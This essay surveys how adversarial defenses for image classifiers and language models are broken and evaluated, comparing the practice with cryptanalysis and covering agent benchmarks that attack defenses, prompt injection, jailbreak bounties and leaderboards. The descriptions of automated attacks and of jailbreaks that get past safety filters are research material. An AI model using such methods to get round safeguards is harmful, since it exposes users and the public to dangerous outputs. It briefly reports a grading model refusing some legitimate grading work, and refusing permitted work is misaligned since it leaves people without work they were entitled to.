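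Randomized defenses are a little harder to check because the same image may get different labels on different runs. Athalye and colleagues therefore sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the defense gave ten wrong answers out of ten.

Attackers could break a defense without making their result checkable, but other people would then have had to trust them, which would have been unwise because attackers made mistakes too. Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The code for the attack on stochastic activation pruning was public for two years before Dhillon and Carlini reported an error in it.

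### The objection that real attackers don't play by these rules

A claim with a stated budget is testable but not necessarily important. Gilmer and colleagues thought that most work on defenses addressed "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. They found well over fifty recent papers with the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small $\ell_p$ budget. The usual justification was that the change had to be invisible, but when they looked for a real product or system whose attackers faced that constraint, they couldn't find a convincing example.

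The papers they criticized had suggested several attacks. The most common was altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. Malware writers can change their programs in any way that keeps them working, and have no reason to keep the changes small. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the license plate to make it unreadable in photographs.

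$\ell_p$ distance is a poor measure even of what people can see. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change by any of these measures. An attacker who is allowed to draw on the image can also do well without any skill. When Gilmer and colleagues drew a single line at a random angle across MNIST digits, half of the attacks on Mądry's network succeeded within six tries, without access to the weights.

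"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposed the test set attack as a simple check on whether a set of rules for attackers made sense. The attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 4.8% of unaltered test images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training. Someone submitting random test images would need about 21 tries on average to fool the ordinarily trained network and about 8 to fool the adversarially trained one.

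Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with this part and added a section arguing that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error for most images almost at once, even if such errors are extremely rare among all possible images.

Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2019 guide in which Carlini and colleagues gave the main reply. These budgets match real threats poorly, but a model that fails within one will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

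Their reasoning works when the realistic attacker can do everything the restricted one can. Someone who may change a photograph in any way that leaves it recognizable may also make tiny changes, so if tiny changes are enough to fool the classifier, this attacker succeeds too. The reasoning is weaker when the realistic attacker lacks some other power. An attacker may not have the weights or may get only a few attempts, and if the image reaches the classifier through a camera, they can't set each pixel exactly. Gilmer and colleagues quoted an earlier warning that an analysis becomes too pessimistic if it gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information. Still, tiny changes computed on public models fooled commercial ones in 2026, so the reply has held up fairly well for photographs that people upload to an AI system.

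The guide also gave two reasons unrelated to criminals for studying small changes: to find out how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and to compare machine vision with human vision. Gilmer and colleagues accepted motives of this kind, but suggested that researchers present the work as machine learning and stop calling it security unless they could describe a realistic attacker.

The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that breaking a defense within its budget refutes the designers' claim, and that a defense that survives may still be of little use. Attackers needed the budget to be precise, but not necessarily realistic. An unrealistic budget mainly hurt the designers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defenses in 2018 worked essentially by training directly for the chosen measure, and the robustness they gained didn't seem to carry over to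 other kinds of attack.

Gilmer and colleagues recognized that the many papers using $\ell_p$ budgets showed how much a quantifiable rule helps later research. A more realistic rule, such as requiring that a picture still clearly show the same person, would have been harder to check because it has no formula. The best automatic measures of whether two pictures have similar content are themselves neural networks, so they may have the same weaknesses as the classifier they would be used to test.

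They suggested keeping some kinds of alteration out of training and testing the network on those, but admitted that this was unlikely to be enough against an intelligent adversary. It is a sensible test of how a network handles unfamiliar changes, but it only covers alterations that the testers thought of.

### Can a machine do the breaking?

If a defense comes with running code, a budget and an automatic check, much of the remaining work of breaking it is programming and search, and a capable program should be able to do some of that. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents do this work, where an agent is a language model that can write and run code, look at the results and decide what to try next. Tramèr and Carlini both worked on the benchmark, although they had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

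To build the test, Carlini, Rando and colleagues began with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 that might propose a defense. From those, they picked by hand 211 that certainly proposed one, had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They could reproduce only 46 papers, or 22%. These gave them 51 working implementations, since some papers proposed several defenses and other researchers had written their own versions of some.

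They stressed that code they couldn't run wasn't necessarily wrong. But a defense that nobody can run is almost as hard to attack as one whose designers never published the code, so releasing code gives attackers a fixed version to test only as long as people can still run it.

An agent gets the code of a defense, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Success doesn't necessarily mean the defense is broken, because the benchmark uses standard budgets, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, instead of the one each designer chose. The benchmark's paper also warns that some defenses may have been tested in simplified versions or with poor settings.

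They also included 24 defenses from a self-study course, which are methods from the research literature rewritten for the course to be as easy to analyze as possible. The March 2025 preprint reported results for single agents. The version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published at ICML that July added a newer model and an ensemble of several agents.

| Version | Attacker | Success on real code | Success on simplified code |
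|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Preprint, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| ICML, July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| ICML, July 2025 | Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The preprint's two best figures, 21% and 75%, come from different models. On real code, the best single agent improved from 21% to 30% between the two versions, and combining agents raised the figure to 37%. The preprint also gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes on real code as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another. The gap between real and simplified code is large with either count.

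The preprint's agents worked in four steps, so it shows at which step the attacks failed. The numbers are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real implementations.

1. Turn the defense into a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each label. The agent managed this for 31.
2. Make that function differentiable (22).
3. Run the fast gradient sign method, to see whether the gradient points in a useful direction (13).
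4. Extend it to an iterative attack such as PGD (11).

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. Another 18 came at the second and third steps, where the agent couldn't get a gradient or got a useless one. In one case, it supplied its own gradient, which just added up the pixel values. Only two defenses resisted after the one-step attack had worked.

Old code was a particular obstacle. Sixteen of the 51 implementations used the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, and no agent succeeded against any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. They seem to have lacked engineering skill more than ideas, since giving an agent the paper that described the defense didn't help, and giving it a published paper that explained how to break the defense didn't help much.

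The comparison between real and simplified code isn't controlled, since the 24 simplified defenses aren't rewritten versions of the 51 real ones. But it fits what human attackers experienced. Athalye and colleagues had spent most of their time getting defenses to run, and the hardest part of their attacks was recovering useful gradients. People could rebuild missing code and approximate missing gradients, but the agents of early 2025 usually couldn't break a defense that lacked either clean code or usable gradients.

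The models in these tests are more than a year old, and agents have since become much better at programming, so the percentages probably understate what an agent could do today. In a different setting, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents with a fixed computing budget and a measurable objective improved on existing algorithms for attacking language models.

Other researchers have automated the process of adapting an attack to a particular defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a document or the output of a tool. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack almost never succeeded against five of the defenses. When the attack was automatically adapted to each defense, it had some success against four of those five, all except Progent.

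Designers of new defenses can now run such a tool themselves, but they still have to decide what a low success rate means. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a defense for language-model agents, describes a trial of AutoDojo with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoDojo succeeded little more often than the original attacks, so the paper left it out of the reported tests. The paper cautions that this result applies only to that attack and model, and that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks. But it gives no success rates for the omitted test, so other researchers can't compare their own attempts with it.

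## How close the likeness to cryptanalysis is

David Wagner, who broke the ten detectors with Carlini in 2017, had helped Schneier design the cipher Twofish in the late 1990s. Twofish was one of five finalists in the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In both cryptography and adversarial-example defense, a designer publishes a claim and other people try to refute it. But cryptographers had more to build on, and for the most important ciphers they had an institution that allowed years for attacks before approving any.

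### The AES competition

AES replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key. An attacker could find the key by trying at most $2^{56}$, or about 72 quadrillion, possibilities. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, described how quickly 56 bits became too few. In 1997, volunteers with thousands of computers found a key in 96 days. A purpose-built machine took 56 hours in 1998, and half that time in early 1999 with help from a network of computers.

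The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the US government, had good reason to choose the replacement in public. In 1993, the government had announced a cipher called SKIPJACK but kept its design secret. The cipher came with a system that let agents with a court order recover people's keys. Five experts examined the cipher and saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few critics changed their minds. The next year, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery system. Smid, who was responsible for developing AES at NIST, wondered whether a larger community would have prevented the flaw. Outsiders could not check the experts' judgment of the cipher itself until the government published the design in 1998. The experts may well have been right, since cryptographers still considered the cipher strong at that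 point.

In September 1997, NIST opened a public contest for ciphers that anyone could inspect and use without paying royalties. It accepted 15 candidates from twelve countries in 1998 and cut them to five in 1999. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) records 37 papers submitted to the final conference and another 136 sets of public comments on the finalists, all of which NIST put online. NIST then chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published the standard in December 2001.

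NIST had no money to pay for outside analysis. It offered the winner the honor of being chosen, and each competing team had a reason to look for weaknesses in its rivals' ciphers. The designer of a defense against adversarial examples only needs to report a higher score than the last paper did, and gains little by showing that the last paper was wrong.

NIST also considered giving each finalist a numerical score, but decided against it because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria. RobustBench, by contrast, ranks defenses by a single number, robust accuracy under one threat model. This makes the comparison clear, but it leaves out almost everything else a user would want to know.

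### Two late breaks

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the public-key schemes in use today. In these schemes, anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt or sign. NIST called for replacements in 2016. In 2022, after several rounds of public review, two prominent candidates failed completely.

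Rainbow was one of three remaining finalists for digital signatures. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations that should be hard to solve for anyone who doesn't know how the owner constructed them. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens recovered the secret key for the smallest parameters in Rainbow's second-round submission in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Those parameters were supposed to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which has $2^{128}$ possible values. A laptop that performs a few billion operations a second gets through roughly $2^{50}$ operations in 53 hours.

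SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, was broken even faster. Each party follows a secret path from one elliptic curve to another, then publishes the final curve and the positions of a few points that the other party needs. NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of review in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), which used those points to recover the secret. The attack took about an hour on a single processor core for SIKE's smallest parameters, and they later reduced this to about ten minutes. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure and that nobody should use it.

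These cases show that years of public review can miss a fatal flaw. Cryptographers had been able to study SIKE's underlying method for eleven years, since 2011. But NIST had not yet standardized either scheme, so users who were waiting for a standard lost nothing.

NIST has since approved other schemes. According to its *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), last updated in June 2026, NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and is still preparing a fourth, based on the Falcon signature scheme. In March 2025, it also selected HQC, a scheme for establishing keys. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* reported that NIST expected to finish that standard in 2027.

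NIST is also running a separate contest for more signature schemes. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, nine candidates advanced to the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) reported that five had dropped out. It called the contest "cryptographic insurance" because the nine come from four mathematical families, and someone may one day break the family on which NIST's main standards rely.

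The nine schemes still in the contest include relatives of both broken schemes, Rainbow and SIKE. Rainbow's designers had added layers to an older scheme called UOV to make it more efficient, and Beullens's attack exploited those layers. UOV is still in the contest, as are three schemes derived from it. SQIsign is too. Like SIKE, it uses secret paths between elliptic curves, but it doesn't publish the extra points that made SIKE breakable. Cryptographers could tell which part of each design had failed and keep working on the rest.

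The teams may also change their designs, as Sabre's designers did, but NIST accepts changes at fixed points and then gives everyone time to attack the new version. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) put the current round at about two years.

### What counts as a break

In *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini described cryptographers' standard for calling a cipher broken. Finding an AES-128 key by brute force takes up to $2^{128}$ attempts. A method that needs $2^{127}$ would still take longer than the universe will last, but cryptographers would call it a break and, he thought, probably start looking for another cipher, because attacks only get better.

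He was right about the terminology, but he overstated how cryptographers would react. In *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (2011), Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues described an attack that recovers an AES-128 key in about $2^{126.1}$ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. People kept using AES-128, because an attack has to save much more work than that before anyone gives up a standard cipher.

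The two fields are about equally strict in what they count as a break. Athalye and colleagues would also have counted a fall from 90% to 85% accuracy as a refutation. The fields differ in how many of their designs withstood attack. AES-128 has lost about two of its 128 bits of security in a quarter of a century, whereas many of the defenses that claimed around 50% accuracy fell to almost nothing the first time somebody outside the team attacked them. Rainbow and SIKE, two cryptographic designs, fell just as far, but machine learning had hardly any defenses that held.

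A cryptographer would consider even the successful defenses failures. Carlini pointed out in the interview that an attacker facing a classifier with 70% robust accuracy can try four images and will probably succeed at least once. If the images are independent, the chance is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key in four tries is about $10^{-38}$.

### Assumptions and margins

Many public-key schemes come with a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people have long studied and believe to be hard. If someone finds a fast solution, the proof is still correct but no longer shows that the scheme is secure, so designers still have to choose the right problem, as SIKE's failure showed.

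Defenses against adversarial examples rarely had such a problem behind them. Their designers usually had a hypothesis about networks, for example that adversarial examples are improbable images or that gradients can't pass through a rounding step. In his slides for *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2019), David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, credited Carlini with calling the field "Pre-Shannon", after Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography a mathematical theory in the 1940s. Evans also asked whether machine learning could ever have threat models as precise as those in cryptography.

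Threat models in cryptography and in adversarial-example research limit the attacker in different ways. An attacker in a chosen-plaintext attack may encrypt any messages and study the results. The designer assumes only that the attacker lacks the key and has limited computing power. An attacker on an image classifier usually has unlimited computing power and no key to find, but may change each pixel only slightly. A cipher designer can therefore aim for security whatever messages the attacker chooses, while the designer of a classifier defense claims to protect only a small region around each photograph.

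AES fits this comparison less well, because it has no proof of security either. Carlini told the interviewer that designers of such ciphers start with a sensible design, run every known attack, change whatever fails and repeat for about 20 years. They can prove that particular kinds of attack will fail, but not that all attacks will. He thought the same process might eventually work in machine learning, though he was skeptical. A cipher only has to be hard to attack, whereas a classifier also has to be useful. He added that analogies between fields are always risky because the differences probably outnumber the similarities.

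AES has a security margin. It encrypts a block of data by repeating the same operation, called a round, ten times with a 128-bit key. Cryptanalysts can test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. By 2000, they had published attacks on six or seven of the ten. If someone had reached nine, cryptographers would have known that the full cipher was close to being broken while it still worked.

Adding rounds also takes little extra computation. DES stayed in use through a similar method, Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys. According to Smid, this takes about three times as long and gives about 112 bits of security, which multiplies the attacker's work by around $2^{56}$. He and colleagues found no comparable gain from combining detectors of adversarial examples.

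Adversarial training has no known setting that lets the designer double the attacker's work each time they add a little more computation. This is probably the deepest difference between the fields, and better reviewing would not have removed it.

Randomized smoothing is an exception to much of this. Its guarantee doesn't depend on a hard problem or on the attacker's computing power, so in that respect it is stronger than anything RSA offers. But Zhang and colleagues noted that the changes it covers are typically too small for a person to see, and that smoothing takes a lot of extra computation.

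### When the attacks came

In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini wrote that cryptographers had produced a "basically perfect" cipher in less than six years, while after more than six years adversarial machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

That comparison isn't quite fair to machine learning, because when the AES designers started in 1997, universities had been teaching cryptography for years and people had been able to attack DES, a public cipher, since the 1970s. In the later interview, Carlini himself spoke of 30 years spent breaking ciphers. Defenses against adversarial examples may be more comparable to ciphers much older than AES, if they are comparable to ciphers at all.

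A defense published at ICLR is also closer to a new cipher in a conference paper than to AES, which won a contest. Cryptographers expect many ciphers published in conference papers to fail. Machine learning had no later stage in which people spent years attacking a few promising designs before recommending one, and conference acceptance ended up taking its place.

The challenges that Mądry and colleagues organized were the nearest equivalent to NIST's cipher competition. But a network trained on CIFAR-10 is a research object, and no government agency or company had to decide whether to rely on it. The NIST competition drew so much scrutiny partly because people knew the winning cipher would go into real products.

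### What the breaking achieved

The clearest gain was in how people tested defenses. Designers began to routinely try adaptive attacks on their own work, and shared tools such as AutoAttack let people test a new defense without writing a basic attack from scratch. In his 2022 slides, Carlini said the field had become very good at evaluating defenses correctly, "if you try hard". He later claimed in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he could tell within two days whether a new defense against adversarial examples worked.

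The attacks also left a short list of methods that people had reason to trust, mainly adversarial training and randomized smoothing. This probably saved much effort. Without the attacks, a designer in 2018 might have built on thermometer encoding, whose claimed accuracy was far higher than that of adversarial training. Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that had surprised him most.

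But most published defenses never faced an outside attack. In their paper on automated attacks, Carlini and colleagues report that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, while their own search found 1,652 possible defense papers. Designers can often learn from the failure of a similar method, but the attackers examined only a small sample.

A few people also did much of the work. When an interviewer asked Carlini about a claim that he had published more attacks than the rest of the field combined, he said it was probably true, at least as of about a year earlier, if it meant defenses of image classifiers broken in papers he had co-written. He said he enjoyed the work and tended to get to a defense before others did. Other people did important work too, including the attacks on adversarial logit pairing and the large tests by Croce and Hein. But a field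 that depends this heavily on one person's interest in breaking defenses doesn't have a dependable way of checking its claims.

One remedy would be to give people more credit for checking others' work. *Position* (2025), a paper on how machine-learning conferences should work, proposed a separate track for refutations and critiques. This might attract more attackers, but designers still wouldn't have to wait for them.

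Reviewers also kept accepting bad defenses. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's paper on Sabre, called Sabre the second defense in two years at IEEE S&P with flaws that qualified reviewers should have noticed easily. Carlini suspected that reviewers found claims of near-perfect robustness more attractive than small improvements. If so, they misread the previous decade, in which small improvements were usually more believable.

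It is harder to establish whether people kept treating broken defenses as sound, because the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One example comes from Carlini and Wagner's paper on the ten detectors, which included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. By 2019, Carlini and colleagues were asking researchers to stop citing the paper as support for such weak tests, and wrote that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having been clearer. So some designers seem to have used a paper about broken defenses to justify the kind of testing that had made those defenses look sound.

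Another case, from privacy research, is InstaHide, a method for disguising training images so that other people could train on them without seeing the originals. Carlini and several colleagues released an attack on it in November 2020. InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize the next month, and Carlini wrote a blog post complaining about the award.

Evans, who had helped design feature squeezing, handled its break more openly. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) reports the detector's 98.2% detection rate on MNIST, but also the adaptive attack by He and colleagues. In slides from the following year, he added a random threshold, which raised the average $\ell_2$ change needed for an untargeted attack from 2.80 to 3.63. But that test used an attack designed for only three fixed thresholds, the same shortcut that had made Xie and colleagues' random resizing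 look strong. The increase may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a better detector.

Some researchers think the breaks also did harm. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argued that the early failures had made people too distrustful of new defenses. It counted 21 relevant papers on attacks and only four on defenses at two leading security conferences in 2023. It also described a team whose reviewers wanted a better adaptive attack than the one the team had tried. The team asked how to improve it but got no answer.

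The count doesn't show how many defense papers the conferences received, or how many of the rejected defenses would have worked. The complaint about the reviewers is more convincing, because designers can't respond to an attack that nobody has described. IEEE S&P, one of the two conferences in that count, also accepted Sabre. Its reviewers may have been too suspicious of defenses in general without checking accepted papers closely enough.

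## The same practice applied to safeguards on language models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce something its safeguards should have blocked, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Researchers have published many defenses against both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-evaluated twelve of them and found none robust, a result similar to those of earlier re-evaluations of adversarial-example defenses.

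Outsiders can still break defenses, but they may learn less from doing so than they did with image classifiers. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argued that the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr had themselves broken many of the image defenses.

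### What counts as harm

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded. With a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful, and no formal definition of "harmful" exists. Rando and colleagues noted that people who aren't experts have trouble judging this. Bomb-making instructions, for example, can look alarming but not work.

There is also no perturbation budget. A developer who wants a model never to explain how to make a nerve agent wants this to hold for every input, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker type anything. This allows trivial attacks, such as typing out a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the attacker has learned nothing. Nobody has a general rule that excludes such cases and keeps the important ones.

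The lack of an attack budget probably matters less than the lack of an exact definition of the forbidden output. Even without a budget, a claim that no input will make a model answer ten particular questions could be true, and a single counterexample would refute it. The term "harmful content" isn't exact enough for this kind of test.

Prompt injection is easier to define. If an attacker wants an agent to send an unauthorized email, anyone can check whether it sent one. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws covers attacks that hijack its agents at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The program excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns.

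### Searching through text

An attacker can raise a pixel value from 0.500 to 0.502 and see whether the loss goes up. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes that are impossible in real text, so it is only a rough guide to which token to try next. Rando and colleagues described the resulting searches as extremely inefficient and close to random.

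Attackers broke thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All despite missing gradients, but they knew exactly what they wanted to maximize. Attackers of language models have no loss function that measures harm, so they use a substitute, such as the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help. But a model can agree and then write nonsense, so this loss isn't consistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues used in 2020, where a higher loss always means a stronger attack.

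As a result, Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand still find better attacks than automatic methods do. Adversarial training worked on images because PGD could produce a strong new attack for every batch, but text has no equivalent, so developers mostly train on attacks they already know. They can't easily use randomized smoothing either, because its proof depends on measuring the distance between two inputs. Developers also add separate classifiers or randomly preprocess the input, but Rando and colleagues wrote that nobody can quantify the security of any of these methods in a well-defined way.

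### Judges and changing systems

A test may produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to label which are harmful. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, including harmless ones. Attackers can also fool the judge.

A less obvious problem arises when the defense resembles the judge. Suppose an unfiltered model gives 1,000 harmful answers, and the judge would flag 900 of them. The developer adds a filter that works in much the same way as the judge and blocks those 900. The judge flags none of the remaining 100, so the measured failure rate is 0% even though the true rate is 10%.

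A defense that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, so researchers also have to measure how useful the model remains. For an image classifier, they could use its accuracy on unaltered test images. People use language models for so many things that no single test can measure their usefulness.

Attackers may also not know exactly what they are testing. Mądry and colleagues published a file that never changed. Many leading language models instead run on their developers' servers, behind filters that outsiders can't see, and the developers may change any part of the system without telling anyone. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Friday, other researchers can't tell whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or just blocked that prompt. Sabre's designers also kept changing their defense, but Carlini could run each new version.

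### Unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning

Filters don't help much once a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone running the model can leave them out. Some researchers therefore try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, which is called unlearning. Others try to build models that resist fine-tuning, the further training an attacker could use to restore a dangerous ability. Outsiders can test both methods on their own computers. In their overview of challenges, Rando and colleagues list reproducibility as a problem for jailbreaks and prompt injection, but not for unlearning or resistance to fine-tuning.

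Unlearning started with an exact definition. Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on the data $D$, and let $U$ be a procedure that removes the influence of one data point $x$. Exact unlearning requires

$$U(A(D), x) \sim A(D \setminus \{x\})$$

where $\sim$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, since training involves random choices. Retraining from scratch without $x$ meets this requirement.

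Developers of language models want to remove whole topics, such as biological weapons, while keeping the model's knowledge of virology. They can't list the data points to delete, because the same knowledge is spread across many texts and overlaps with ordinary biology. Training a second model without those texts, for comparison, would be very expensive. Testers can instead check whether the model still reveals the information, but several studies cited by Rando and colleagues showed that a model may fail to produce information that is still in its weights. Gradient masking misled the designers of image defenses in much the same way.

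A claim of resistance to fine-tuning is even harder to test well, because the attacker can change the model as well as the input. Such a claim would have made no sense for image classifiers, since anyone allowed to retrain one could make it inaccurate. An attacker who wants weapons information from a language model needs it to give useful answers on that subject, but doesn't care if it gets worse at everything else. The tester has to search over the weights, which often have about 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input. The tester also has more settings to choose, and a bad choice for any of them can make the attack too weak. Rando and colleagues reported that attackers could already break many recently proposed defenses of this kind.

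Designers could still set a budget for attackers, claiming, for example, that no one can raise the model's score on a particular test above 30% by fine-tuning it on up to 1,000 examples with up to $500 of computing. A real attacker could ignore those limits, just as they ignored $\ell_p$ budgets, but outsiders could refute the claim and designers could compare their methods.

### Where the pessimism may go too far

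Rando and colleagues discussed several objections to their position, including that the problems look harder because researchers have finally started working on real ones. Researchers could have defined artificial problems for language models too, such as letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words, but mostly chose not to. Gilmer and colleagues had objected to toy games, but Rando and colleagues wanted more small, well-defined problems, at least from researchers whose aim was scientific understanding. They accepted that demonstrating a real vulnerability can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely.

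Another objection is that jailbreaks might be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, whereas a classifier has to keep recognizing cats while it resists attacks. Rando and colleagues replied that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what it means for a model never to reveal it, or to test that it never will. They were also wary of methods that look for signs of harmful behavior in a model's internal activations, because Carlini and Wagner had defeated similar detectors for images.

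Some people also argue that several imperfect layers of protection may be enough, or that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agreed that layers had helped protect users, but objected that complicated, secret systems prevent rigorous testing. They accepted that newer models might resist typical attacks better, but saw little improvement against the worst ones.

That last judgment may be too harsh if the effort an attack requires counts as security. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though his team at the UK AI Security Institute had still broken every system it tested. Seven hours is very little by the standards of cryptography, but it may discourage some attackers and gives a developer more time to notice them.

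### Tests with fixed terms

The best-documented public test of a safeguard like those used on deployed models took place in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check what users send to a model and what it sends back. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Because results on attacks chosen by the developer are weak evidence, the company also invited outsiders to try to break the filters.

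In a bounty program, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. To succeed, they had to find a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The public demonstration ran for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight until the last two days, when four entrants did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

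These terms restored much of what attackers of image classifiers had relied on. The claim was precise because the questions were fixed and anyone could understand what entrants had to do. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration. An automatic grader quickly checked whether an answer was detailed enough, so entrants could make many attempts and learn from each one. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have no such grader and might have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

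Claude, itself a language model, graded the submissions by comparing each answer with one from a model without safeguards and deciding whether they shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. That seems accurate enough for a contest. But entrants didn't have the weights, and outsiders had to trust Anthropic's decision about which of the four jailbreaks was universal.

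In early 2026, Anthropic described a successor that uses the model's internal values to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. Anthropic reported that testers found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and that the additional computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%. It also argued that internal values are harder to manipulate than outputs. Its evidence supports this for outsiders who can only send inputs and read outputs. That doesn't conflict with Carlini and Wagner's 2017 result, because they had the detector's weights when they manipulated internal values.

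OpenAI has used similar rules. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one product and five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made the program permanent but kept it private, and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The rules are precise enough that a successful prompt would refute a claim that the safeguards work, but they don't show whether the safeguards held.

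### One set of attacks for four models

Each of these tests covered one company's system, so nobody could use them to compare companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four leading models. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it combined publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts, and tried them in five risk areas, including cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

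| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. This supports the claim that people are still better than automatic search at finding attacks, although random search was good enough for the two weaker models.

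$14,200 is about 245 times $58, a difference of roughly eight bits of security in cryptographic terms. But the costs depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and the test didn't measure how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

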